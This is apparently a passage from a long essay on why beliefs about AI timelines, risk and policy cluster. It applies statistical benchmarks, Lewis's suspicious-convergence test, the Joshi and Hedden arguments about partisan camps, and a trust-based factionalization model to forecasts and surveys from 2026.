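We can rewrite the formula as R = b + (a − b)·T. Raising T by one standard deviation therefore raises R by (a − b) × SD(T). If people's other reasons for disagreeing about risk are unrelated to T, dividing by the standard deviation of R gives the correlation:

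r = (a − b) × SD(T) / SD(R)

The leaders' risk estimates had a standard deviation of 0.242. The organizers asked for dates instead of T, so we have to assume a standard deviation for T. We use 0.25, which would mean wide disagreement, about as much as if people's probabilities were spread evenly from 7% to 93%. The predicted correlation is then 0.15 × 0.25 / 0.242, or about 0.155.

The observed correlation had a magnitude of 0.25. On these assumptions, that is about 0.095 more than the logic of the questions warrants. But with 59 people, this difference is less than one standard error. A survey would need about 400 people for a difference that small to be statistically significant.

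McAleese's guess that each year of delay lowers risk by one point gives a similar benchmark. If the leaders' dates have a standard deviation of about four years, the correlation should be 4 / 24.2, or about 0.165. The agreement is mostly luck, because McAleese aims only to be within a factor of ten, and a tenth of a point per year would give a correlation of less than 0.02.

The verdict on the safety leaders changes completely with a and b:

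| Risk if AGI is early (a) | Risk if it isn't (b) | Predicted correlation | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| 40% | 16% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.41 | −0.16 |

The values of a and b affect the correlation only through the gap between them. For example, 30% and 15% are too low to produce the leaders' average risk estimate of 34%, but raising both by 12 points would fix that without changing the correlation. In the last row, the leaders' answers correlate less than the logic of the questions warrants.

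The right gap between a and b depends on how much extra time would help. Both are very high if alignment is practically impossible, as Yampolskiy thinks, and very low if it is easy. In either case, timelines make little difference to risk, so nearly all of the observed correlation looks like excess. The gap is widest for people who think alignment is solvable but needs decades of work. Estimating how much of the correlation is excess therefore requires taking a position on how hard alignment is.

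The benchmark also leaves out beliefs that affect both answers. Suppose half of the leaders think AI can improve itself very quickly. Because of this, they rate early AGI as 20 points more likely than the others do, and they also see 10 points more risk for reasons unrelated to the date. That would raise the predicted correlation by about 0.08, to about 0.24, which is almost exactly what the survey found.

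### Which answers should go together

Like the benchmark, the ratings below depend on contested judgements. They also depend on wording, because a small change to a question can create or remove a link.

| Pair | Warranted link | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and overall risk | Weak: earlier is riskier | Less time to prepare | Today's methods may be unusually safe |
| Timeline and takeoff | Weak, and its direction is disputed | The same obstacles could slow both | Spare computing power builds up with time |
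| Takeoff and the chance of aligning AI in time | Strong | Trusted AIs can't check much stronger ones | Alignment may fail, or succeed, at any speed |
| Takeoff and the technical difficulty of alignment | None or weak | Most reasons for difficulty don't involve speed | A belief about AI's limits may affect both |
| Alignment difficulty and how competent institutions are | None | The direct evidence is separate | Few people judge the two separately |
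| Alignment difficulty and whether institutions succeed | Weak | Harder alignment rewards companies that skip it | Visible failures could prompt action |
| Capability and overall economic growth | Strong near full automation, weaker before | People stop being the bottleneck | Energy, hardware and slow adoption |
| Chance of rapid progress and growth if it happens | None | The growth forecast already assumes the progress | People may imagine different versions of rapid progress |

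## Suspicious convergence as a test

Suspicious convergence is a simpler test than estimating how much correlation is warranted, which requires a large survey and a position on how hard alignment is. It needs only one person's arguments. If separate considerations all favor what someone already believed, that person may have formed the belief first and found the arguments later. Gregory Lewis described the test in a 2016 essay on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways of doing good.

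### The opera example

Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. His friend Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare. Oliver answers that giving to the opera is best for that too. Eleanor now has reason to think that Oliver loves opera and went looking for arguments to support giving to it.

Her suspicion has a statistical basis. Even if charities that are good for the arts tend to be good for welfare, the best charity for the arts will rarely be the best for welfare. This is partly because excelling at one thing can mean giving up some of another. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite runners and elite throwers train for different things. It is also partly chance, since many charities are nearly as good for the arts as the opera, and one of them will probably do better than the opera on the other things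 that affect welfare.

Suppose there are 100 charities, and the ten best for the arts are also the ten best for welfare, but their order within the ten on one measure is unrelated to their order on the other. Even with this very strong link, an opera that ranks first for the arts has only a 10% chance of also ranking first for welfare.

Lewis gives three conditions that make a joint winner less surprising. One is a small number of options. If there are only two, and their scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, the better one for the arts is also better for welfare two times in three. Another is a strong correlation between the measures, which is why it isn't surprising when the best 100-meter runner also wins the 200 meters. The last is a spread of scores with a few extreme values, since an option far ahead of the rest on one measure can do worse than expected on the other and still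 come first.

### Beliefs about facts are different

The argument is about picking the best of many options, but forming a belief about a fact is not a choice of that kind. Suppose five questions about AI each have a worrying answer and a reassuring one, equally likely and independent. The worrying answer would be true on all five about 3% of the time. That is unusual, but if a thousand charities had unrelated scores on two measures, the chance that the same charity came first on both would be about thirty times smaller. Any justified links between the AI questions make a full set of worrying answers more likely. Trade-offs are also mostly absent, because the world doesn't generally tend to be safer in one respect when it is more dangerous in another.

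So a person isn't suspect just for giving five worrying answers or five reassuring ones. The test works better on policies, because a policy is one option among many. The alternatives to a pause in AI development, for example, include slower scaling, outside audits and liability laws. Someone who says a pause is best for alignment, security, jobs and democracy is making the same kind of claim as Oliver.

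Even then, it matters whether the person chose the policy before or after looking at the considerations. Suppose five independent considerations each have an even chance of favoring a pause, and an open-minded person counts them and sides with the majority. On average, 3.4 of the five will support the policy they choose. All five will support it only one time in 16. Most people who reason like this should therefore be able to name something that counts against their own policy.

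A whole camp could reach five out of five by looking at the same evidence. But two camps with opposite policies can both reach five out of five only if they disagree about every consideration, and that disagreement would also need explaining.

The AI Futures Project's case for a pause is somewhat one-sided in this way. Lifland and colleagues have doubts about alignment and fear that China would steal the training recipe, and they also argue in their November 2026 post that using a misaligned AI to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. The argument about China could easily have gone the other way, since supporters of acceleration also worry about China but see that as a reason to hurry.

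An example from the optimistic side is the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, an interactive page based on the book *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*. Its default settings assume that a pause would drive development into secret laboratories, that these wouldn't share what they learned about alignment, that defensive technology would slow down, and that the world would wait longer for an aligned superintelligence to deal with other dangers. They also assume that a pause would delay superintelligence from 8 years away to 19, which ought to give alignment researchers more time. Yet the default risk of catastrophe per laboratory is 38% with a pause and 8% without one.

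### Did the change of mind spread?

Lewis's main clue is a lack of belief propagation, where someone changes one belief but not closely related ones. One of his examples is people who become convinced that the far future matters most, then find new reasons to stay in their current career.

To test for suspicious convergence, we can list the beliefs that a piece of news should change, in which direction and by roughly how much, before looking at how a person reacted to it. The list should include at least one change that would make the person's favorite policy look worse. Then we compare the list with what the person says.

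The AI Futures Project reported in a post that AI is speeding up AI research much more than its model had predicted. This implies less time to solve alignment and less time for governments to act, and both strengthen the case for a pause. But Kokotajlo has also argued that a later arrival would mean a faster takeoff, because there would be so many spare chips. By that reasoning, an earlier arrival should be slightly reassuring about takeoff and make a pause slightly less attractive. The implications in the post's opening summary all favor a pause. This counts slightly against the post, since the team was hurrying to publish and may think the reassuring effect is tiny.

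The calculator is easier to test because anyone can change its settings. With 12 secret laboratories that must all succeed, a 38% risk for each gives a 99.7% chance that at least one fails. Cutting the risk per laboratory to the 8% used for open development still leaves a 63% chance. The case against a pause therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a pause would produce a dozen secret projects, any of which could destroy the world, and hardly at all on the risk per laboratory.

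A person can reasonably keep a policy view after changing their mind about one premise if the view rests on another. But then the first premise did little to support the view, and they shouldn't count it as a separate reason.

### The forecast revisions of 2026

Several groups changed their forecasts during 2026, which gives us a chance to see whether other beliefs moved too.

The AI Futures Project revised its timelines repeatedly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported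 only slightly shorter timelines.

The large change came in November. Until then, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development.

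The team's policy view did change with its forecast, as it should have, but more in urgency than in direction. The team had published both *AI 2040* and a proposal for regulating American companies before the August update, so it already supported slowing down. On the new forecast, the 2029 deal in *AI 2040* would probably come too late, so the November post calls for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement later.

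The comparison isn't possible for risk, because the post's summary has new dates but no new p(doom), and there don't seem to be comparable estimates from the team before and after the METR report.

Other people's reactions are mostly anecdotes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause. Those views fit together, but knowing what he thinks now doesn't show which of them changed. Mowshowitz also thinks many people should have revised their timelines sooner, because the companies had been describing their internal pace for months. If so, people had already failed to update their timelines before the question of updating on risk arose.

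In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) makes a complaint much like Lewis's point about careers. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence may arrive around early 2028, and that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that probably won't produce results within 6 to 12 months. He argues that they should switch to lobbying AI companies, California or the federal government for a slowdown. Their current plans could reflect poor propagation, but his post came out eight days after METR's report, and few people change jobs that fast. A plan that takes five years to produce results may also be sensible for someone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a 30% chance, and Mowshowitz warns against plans that fail if events take longer.

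LEAP has better data, but on a less useful question. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the panel's eighth wave in April and May 2026 and repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

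These averages hide movement in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and the other 74% stayed within a point of their old answer. The scale also measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad, so someone who expects AI to end disease and someone who expects it to end humanity could both move from 8 to 10.

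LEAP has not published an earlier round of the panel's AGI dates or catastrophic risk estimates for comparison, and neither wave's published results include panelists' views on what governments should do. So LEAP can't yet show whether risk estimates or policy views change with timelines.

Conditional forecasts can show roughly how far risk estimates should move with expected AI progress. In its ninth survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert said 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason for the difference is that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

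If we treat those medians as one person's views, moving 10 points of probability from slow progress to rapid progress should raise that person's risk estimate by 0.1 × 8, or 0.8 points. Many people round their answers by more than that. An expert who becomes much more confident of rapid progress and still gives the same risk estimate may have taken the change into account and then rounded it away.

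Both waves came before METR's November report, so asking the same panelists the same questions again would be a good test. With 264 people, the correlation between changes in their timelines and changes in their risk estimates would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September on which several leading AI models continually forecast catastrophic risks. These forecasts could give a rough idea of how far the news should have moved people, though they aren't anyone's beliefs.

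### Order and migration

Another of Lewis's tests is whether the order in which people heard the arguments predicts what they now think. Suppose 200 people have heard the cases for and against a pause, and chance decided which case each person heard first. If 60 of the 100 who heard the case for a pause first now support one, compared with only 40 of the 100 who heard the case against it first, the order has probably affected their views. The merits of the arguments can't explain the gap.

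For a pessimist, the relevant comparison is between people who read about misaligned superintelligence before learning machine learning and people who learned machine learning first. For an optimist, we might compare people who first encountered AI as a useful product with people who first encountered it as a danger. None of the surveys described so far reports this order. Even if one did, people choose what they read, so a researcher would need to assign the order at random. A difference between the groups' views would then show that at least one group was biased, but not which one.

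Lewis also suggests looking at how able people change their minds. If good thinkers tend to move from one camp to the other, that is some evidence for the second camp. The well-known changes of mind in 2026 seem to favor short timelines. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. LEAP's repeat respondents were much more evenly split in which way they moved, although they answered before the METR report.

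Lewis points out that counting converts can mislead. People usually meet the better-known view first, so most switching will be towards the more obscure one whatever its merits. If 1,000 people hold the familiar view and 100 hold the obscure one, and 5% of each group switches, 50 people will move towards the obscure view and 5 will move the other way. Pessimists who list converts from ordinary machine learning, and optimists who list people who have stopped fearing superintelligence, should therefore compare the rates of switching rather than the number of converts.

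### Insider knowledge and cheap accusations

Even if the tests suggest bias, Oliver could still be right about the opera. If he would defend it whether or not it was the best choice, Eleanor learns almost nothing from his defense. For example, if he would defend it 95% of the time if it were best and 90% of the time if it weren't, someone who began with even odds should move to about 51%. Eleanor therefore has a reason to ignore Oliver's enthusiasm, but not to conclude that he is wrong, and his arguments may still contain facts she didn't know.

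Each side can also accuse the other of bias. A pessimist can point to an optimist's shares in an AI company, and the optimist can point to the pessimist's friends and funders. Lewis couldn't think of good examples of suspicious convergence among supporters of far-future causes, and suspected this was due to his own bias or a selection effect. He admitted that he had made suspiciously convergent arguments himself, for charities that fight global poverty.

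The hardest problem is telling inside knowledge from bias. Opera lovers may be biased toward opera, but they may also know more about what it does for people. Lewis suggests checking whether insiders are better than others at predicting things that everyone can later observe.

Todd (2026) reports such a check in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: things they expected within 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months. In late 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had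 solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Many readers accused Todd himself of falling for company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But his forecasts underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Readers who discounted his forecasts because they suspected bias would have ended up further from the truth.

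Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own, so the comparison isn't neutral. But it is fairly good evidence that company leaders knew something about the pace of AI that outsiders didn't. It is much weaker evidence for their belief that they can align what they build, because 18 months of benchmark scores and revenue figures don't test that.

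## Does belonging to a camp show that you are wrong?

Gregory Lewis's tests assess how one person argues. The philosophers Michael Huemer and Hrishikesh Joshi think there can be grounds for doubt before anyone argues. If people have split into two camps with opposite answers to many unrelated questions, they say, probably neither camp is right about everything. Brian Hedden, by contrast, thinks belonging to a camp should make you more confident that you are right about everything. All three write about American politics, but Joshi says his argument applies wherever camps disagree about enough unrelated questions.

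### The argument against both camps

Huemer, in *Why people are irrational about politics*, concludes that irrationality explains lasting political disagreement better than hard questions or a lack of evidence. Part of his case is about clusters of belief, and Joshi develops it into a full argument:

1. Two camps give opposite answers to many orthogonal questions.
2. Suppose one camp is right about all of them.
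3. The other camp is then wrong about all of them.
4. Ignorance can't explain this, because someone who guesses on yes/no questions gets about half of them right.
5. So the members of the other camp must form beliefs in a way that reliably leads them to the wrong answer on one unrelated subject after another. Joshi calls such people "anti-reliable".
6. No plausible psychology works like that.
7. So probably neither camp is right about everything, and members of both should be less confident.

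Joshi contrasts politics with a hard physics exam, where physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would scatter. Someone guessing on ten yes/no questions has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing all ten, so the exam would not produce a second cluster around the wrong answers. Huemer makes the same point in his chapter in the anthology *Philosophy, Politics, and Economics* (2016). A talent for finding the truth could explain why some people share a set of true beliefs, but not why a second group holds the opposite set.

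As evidence that American political opinion clusters, Joshi uses data Simon Cullen collected online from 406 people. They rated nine claims on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation, produced a single component that explained 44.2% of it. If the nine answers had been unrelated, the best combination would have captured only a little over a ninth. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.37, ignoring sign, the figure would be the same 44.2%.

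More than half of the variation lies outside that component, so many people must hold mixed views. Joshi's argument doesn't apply to someone who sides with each camp about equally often. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for the AI cruxes.

### One mistake can cause many

Joshi allows an exception for people who make one basic mistake, like the engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity. His political example is Bob, a libertarian who thinks the state should pay for police, courts and little else. If that principle is false, Bob will also be wrong about health spending, unemployment insurance and housing subsidies, even if he isn't generally prone to error.

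The exception helps less if a camp needs several principles. If five separate principles lie behind nine disputes, the camp's members still have to explain why the other camp got all five wrong. Someone guessing at yes/no questions would get both of two wrong one time in four, all of five wrong one time in 32, and all of nine wrong one time in 512.

In the AI debate, the core error is most likely to be about how far AI can exceed human ability, since that belief affects several of the others. It could also be about how much the world outside the laboratory slows AI down. If Narayanan and Kapoor overestimate these delays, or the AI Futures Project underestimates them, either mistake could lead to further errors about timelines, takeoff and economic effects.

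Neither belief settles whether training gives an AI the goals its developers intended, or whether governments are competent. If we count AI's power and speed as one question, there are perhaps three separate questions. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, which is often enough to need no special explanation. Joshi's argument is therefore much weaker against the AI camps than against political parties.

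Dellsén's *Interthematic Polarization* gives two further replies to Joshi. First, a camp can be wrong about many unrelated things because its members rely on misleading sources, such as an unreliable news outlet, even if their psychology is normal. Second, trusting a camp doesn't mean believing that it is always right. It makes sense to listen to a weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time, although the chance that ten of those forecasts are all correct is only 35%. Someone can likewise trust the AI Futures Project more than its critics and still expect it to be wrong about something important.

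### Hedden's reply

Hedden objects that Joshi looks only at the questions the camps dispute. Liberals and conservatives agree that slavery should be illegal and that the United States shouldn't launch a nuclear strike on Britain, but people don't think of these as political questions because the camps don't argue about them. Suppose there are 25 questions, and one camp is right about all of them while the other is right about 15. They will agree on those 15 and disagree on the other ten, so the less accurate camp will be wrong on every disputed question even though it does better than chance overall.

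That removes the need for anti-reliable people, but so many people making the same mistakes still needs an explanation. Hedden's is that they follow a leader. His model works like this:

- A large population faces a set of orthogonal yes/no questions.
- Chance picks some people as potential opinion leaders.
- Each of the others may follow one of these leaders, also picked by chance, and copy all of that leader's answers.
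- Everyone else thinks independently, as the leaders do. On each question, independent thinkers all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, which Hedden calls their competence.

The independent thinkers are like people tossing coins weighted towards heads, where heads is a right answer. With ten questions and 60% competence, the most common score is six. But there are 210 different ways to get exactly six right and only one way to get all ten. The probability of one particular set of answers, with m of them right, is:

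0.6^m × 0.4^(10 − m)

This gives 0.0060 for the set with all ten right, 0.0040 for each set with one mistake, and 0.0012 for each set with six right. Getting all ten right is rare, but more common than any other particular set of answers. The argument also works for questions with more than two answers, such as the year AGI will arrive, as long as people are more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer.

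In a large enough population, the independent thinkers therefore form a cluster around the truth, while the followers form clusters around their leaders. Hedden says that if we find two clusters, we should think that one of them is the one around the truth. An individual has only a 0.006 chance of being right about everything, but someone at the core of one of the two clusters has a chance of about 0.5.

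But Hedden says that a camp member without evidence about which cluster is which should lower their confidence in any disputed answer to about 0.5 and raise their confidence in the answers both clusters give to nearly 1. The same goes for an outsider who learns what the two camps believe.

For someone at the core of a cluster, learning about the clusters raises confidence in the whole package but lowers confidence in each disputed part. With 60% competence, a leader gets six of the ten questions right on average, so the two clusters dispute the other four. Someone who knew nothing about the clusters would have a 60% chance of being right on each of those four and a 13% chance of being right on all of them (0.6^4). At the core of a cluster, both chances are 50%, because one cluster is right about all four and the other is wrong about all four.

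The cruxes of AI risk are disputed questions by definition. Joshi and Hedden similarly advise that, without further evidence, members of both camps should be less sure of each answer to these questions.

### Would a truth cluster show up in a small field?

Hedden assumes a population so large that the share of people who hold each set of answers closely matches the probability of that set. AI risk is a much smaller field. The LEAP panel that Murphy and colleagues describe has 339 experts. If they all thought independently and each had a 60% chance of answering each of ten orthogonal questions correctly, we would expect about two to get all ten right. On average, 1.4 experts would hold any particular set of answers with one mistake.

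A difference of less than one person is too small to detect. There would be about a one in eight chance that nobody was right about everything, and a more than four in five chance that some set of answers containing mistakes would have more holders than the fully correct set. It would take about 10,000 independent experts for the correct set to lead any particular set with one mistake by two standard errors.

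The result depends heavily on competence and on the number of questions. The table gives the expected number of people among 339 independent experts.

| Competence | Questions | Right about everything | Each set with one mistake | Wrong about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 4 | 44 | 29 | 9 |
| 80% | 10 | 36 | 9 | Almost 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

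With only four questions, a truth cluster could be visible even in a field this small, but followers would still make it hard to find. Suppose there are ten questions, and half of the 339 experts follow one of two leaders, about 85 each. On average, only one independent expert would be right about everything, so anyone looking for camps would find the two groups of followers. A member's chance of being right about everything would again be 0.006.

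Agreement between the camps would also be weaker evidence that they are right. Two leaders who are each right 60% of the time agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the wrong answer 16% of the time. When they agree, they are right 69% of the time, well short of near certainty.

A larger population doesn't solve this, because the proportions stay the same. If half the people are divided among ten leaders, each group of followers is about 17 times as large as the group that is right about everything. Hedden accepts that the truth cluster needn't be big or prominent. He says members of a prominent camp should become more confident unless they already have reason to believe that neither camp is the truth cluster. With these numbers, the size of the camps gives them such a reason.

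### Can people beat chance on unprecedented events?

Hedden's model also assumes that independent thinkers are right more often than not and that their errors are unrelated. These assumptions come from Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. When they hold, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows.

Dietrich (2008) argues that no way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains the conflict. People who have never met can make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence. We can allow for this by asking whether their errors are unrelated given the evidence they share. But when that evidence is misleading, each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

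Suppose the shared evidence is sound on three questions in four and misleading on the rest. If 70% of independent thinkers answer correctly when the evidence is sound, and 30% do when it is misleading, they still get 60% of answers right on average. But the most popular answer will be wrong on one question in four, however many people consider it. If each of ten questions has an independent one in four chance of misleading evidence, the most popular set of answers will be entirely right only about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

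Nobody seems to have published a reply to Hedden as of early December 2026, but Dellsén's reply to Joshi could serve as the start of one. If misleading sources can make a whole camp wrong about many subjects, its members may be thinking for themselves and still doing worse than chance.

AI forecasters have already made a shared error of this kind. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. AI agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day, so both forecasts were almost certainly too low. If the institute had asked whether AI would pass four hours,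 most panelists would probably have said no.

That question only required people to extend a measured trend by a few months. We have no trend to extend and no past cases to score for the question of whether people can keep control of a superintelligence. People may still do better than chance, since some of what they know about software, incentives and governments should carry over. But if their competence were 40%, the largest cluster of independent thinkers would be the one that is wrong on every question, as the last row of the table shows. Hedden calls better-than-chance thinking a minimal assumption, but it is a substantial one for AI risk.

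### Telling a truth cluster from a group of followers

Hedden's figure of 0.5 applies to someone with no evidence about which camp is which. He says the most important evidence is whatever bears directly on the disputed questions. Someone who has studied that evidence well can reasonably be much more than 50% confident in an answer the other camp rejects. Joshi is more skeptical of partisans who repeat their arguments. He compares them to a father who learns that most parents think their own two-year-old is the cutest in the world, and responds by telling everyone to look at his child.

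Direct evidence is more convincing if both camps agreed beforehand on what it would show. Forecasts of measurable AI progress come close to this, and Todd's comparison suggests that people who expected fast progress have been more accurate. Nobody has a similar record for predictions about aligning superintelligence.

People can also ask themselves how they came to hold their beliefs. In Hedden's two-cluster model, someone who realizes that they followed a leader should become nearly certain that the other camp is right. This is poor advice in a field where both camps may consist mostly of followers.

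Introspection is also unreliable. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi argues that people whose beliefs respond to social rewards will sincerely think they followed the evidence. He expects social rewards to shape a belief when being wrong does the individual almost no harm, other people scrutinize the belief, and the evidence is too complex to check easily. The evidence on AI risk is complex, and most people suffer no personal harm from an inaccurate p(doom). But a wrong timeline can lose an investor money or damage a forecaster's reputation. By Joshi's criteria, we should trust these investors' and forecasters' timelines more than their opinions about alignment.

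Following a leader isn't necessarily irrational. In Hedden's model, followers are on average right as often as people who think for themselves. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people may trust their own side because they think it is more likely to be right, rather than because they want to fit in.

How closely a camp's members agree might also help distinguish followers from independent thinkers. If people answer ten questions independently, with a 60% chance of getting each one right, about seven people make exactly one mistake for every person who makes none. Among followers who copy everything, hardly anyone differs on just one answer. If they copy each answer with 90% probability, about one person differs on a single answer for every person who copies all ten. So a camp in which many people hold exactly the same views looks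 more like a group of followers.

Independent thinkers who each had a 90% chance of answering any question correctly would produce the same pattern of answers as those followers. Close agreement within a camp could therefore mean that its members are very obedient or that they are very good at finding the truth. None of the surveys described so far reports how many people hold each complete set of answers, so we can't yet tell how closely members of the AI camps agree.

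### What each camp should conclude

Joshi's argument applies most to people who confidently hold many unrelated positions. In the AI debate, this is the camp that expects fast progress but thinks the risk can be reduced, because it takes a side on all four cruxes. Its forecasts of early dates and a fast takeoff both depend largely on AI automating AI research, but its views on alignment and on governments need separate support. Its members should be noticeably less confident in the whole package than in any one part.

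The normal-technology camp has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so finding the economic argument convincing is little reason to be confident in the safety one. Supporters of acceleration need to be right both that the winner of the race gains a decisive advantage and that developers can control what they build. The catastrophe-by-default camp avoids most of Joshi's criticism because its case depends mostly on alignment being far beyond current methods, not on a date or a speed. If it is wrong about alignment, its case fails. People who put present harms first reject several of the questions, and neither argument applies much to them.

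Joshi recommends looking for the evidence that the other side relies on, rather than switching a few opinions at random to look balanced. A person can also keep the same view in a less extreme form, for example by moving an expected AGI date from 2028 to 2032.

Hedden's model applies equally to every camp. If there are four camps, one of them is the truth cluster, and nothing shows which, then a core member of any camp has a 25% chance of being right about everything. Their confidence in a particular answer should match the share of camps that give it. In a field as small as AI risk, the chance of being right about everything is probably lower, because all four camps may have formed around leaders, so there may be no truth cluster.

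Giving two camps' estimates equal weight can require one camp to change its view much more than the other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Someone who thought each group equally likely to have the right figure would estimate about 10%. To reach that estimate, the concerned group would have to halve theirs, while the skeptics would have to multiply theirs by more than 80. The skeptics would probably also have to change their minds about policy, since a 10% chance of catastrophe justifies much more expensive precautions than a 0.12% chance.

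## Communities: sorting, trust and reinforcement

In Hedden's model, clusters of mistaken people form because followers copy everything a leader believes. Communities can also bundle beliefs without a leader or copying. Four mechanisms could be bundling beliefs in the AI camps, and each should produce different evidence.

| Mechanism | What happens | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | People join a community because they already agree with it | Newcomers hold the package before they join |
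| Deference | People adopt the answers of someone they respect | Many people change their answers soon after one person does, even on questions they haven't studied |
| Trust limited to those who agree | People discount evidence from anyone whose other answers differ from theirs | The same finding persuades people or doesn't, depending on who reports it |
| Pressure to conform | People hide unpopular views or give them up | Anonymous answers differ from public ones |

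Sorting changes only who belongs to a community, and so what a survey of that community finds. It doesn't change anybody's mind, so it can't create a correlation across the whole population. But it strengthens the other mechanisms, because people who have joined a like-minded community mostly hear from others who agree with them.

These traces are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) give the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may be friends because they are both thrill-seekers, or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if a hidden trait affects both who befriends whom and how people behave, records of friendships and behavior can't show how much friends influence each other. To estimate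 that influence, researchers have to measure the trait, make strong assumptions or run an experiment.

Suppose two colleagues at an AI safety organization both shortened their timelines in November 2026. One may have persuaded the other. Both may tend to take trend lines seriously, which is why they work there. Or both may have read METR's report. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns about this last possibility, because people with social ties also tend to share surroundings.

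Influence can also make an irrelevant trait look important. If mathematicians mostly befriend other mathematicians and copy their timelines, a survey could find that mathematical training predicts timelines even though the training has no effect on them.

### Factions without bias or pressure

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses a computer model to show how limited trust can make unrelated beliefs cluster. We can picture the simulated agents as doctors who each choose between an old and a new pill for migraine, and separately between an old and a new pill for asthma. The doctors know that the old pills work half the time, but they don't know whether the new ones are better or worse. The new pills are in fact slightly better.

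1. Each doctor starts with a random probability that the new migraine pill is better, and another for the asthma pill.
2. In each round, every doctor gives a fixed number of patients whichever pill seems better for each illness. Doctors who prefer an old pill learn nothing about the new one from their own patients.
3. All the doctors honestly share their results with everyone else.
4. They update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but give less weight to results from doctors whose beliefs are further from their own.

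The distance between two doctors, d, depends on both illnesses. If p and q are one doctor's two probabilities and p′ and q′ are the other's, then:

d = √((p − p′)² + (q − q′)²)

In Weatherall and O'Connor's updating rule, m sets how quickly trust falls with distance, d. As long as m × d is no more than 1, a doctor's belief shifts by 1 − m × d times as much as it would with full trust.

Suppose Ana and Ben both give the new asthma pill a 60% chance of being better, but Ana gives the new migraine pill 90% and Ben gives it 10%. The distance between their beliefs is 0.8. If m is 1, Ben's asthma results shift Ana's belief about the asthma pill only 20% as much as the same results would from a doctor who shared all her beliefs. If m is 1.25, she ignores his asthma results, even though they agree about asthma.

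If m is higher still, in one version of the model, Ana shifts her belief in the opposite direction from Ben's evidence. Some people in AI safety worry about a similar reaction to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is skeptical of current AI methods. If nobody in a group takes him seriously, hearing that he doubts deep learning might make its members expect AGI even sooner.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. When everyone trusted everyone, the group always ended in agreement, though sometimes on the wrong answer. Lasting splits were also impossible with m below about 0.71, because the greatest possible distance d is √2, which keeps m × d below 1. As m rose further, splits on both questions became more common until they were "practically guaranteed".

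In the groups that split on both questions, the two beliefs correlated more strongly at every setting than they did when doctors judged each other separately on each illness. The correlation was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust, because at very high levels the group broke into four factions, one for each combination of answers. Adding a third question gave the same pattern, though the extra correlation was usually smaller.

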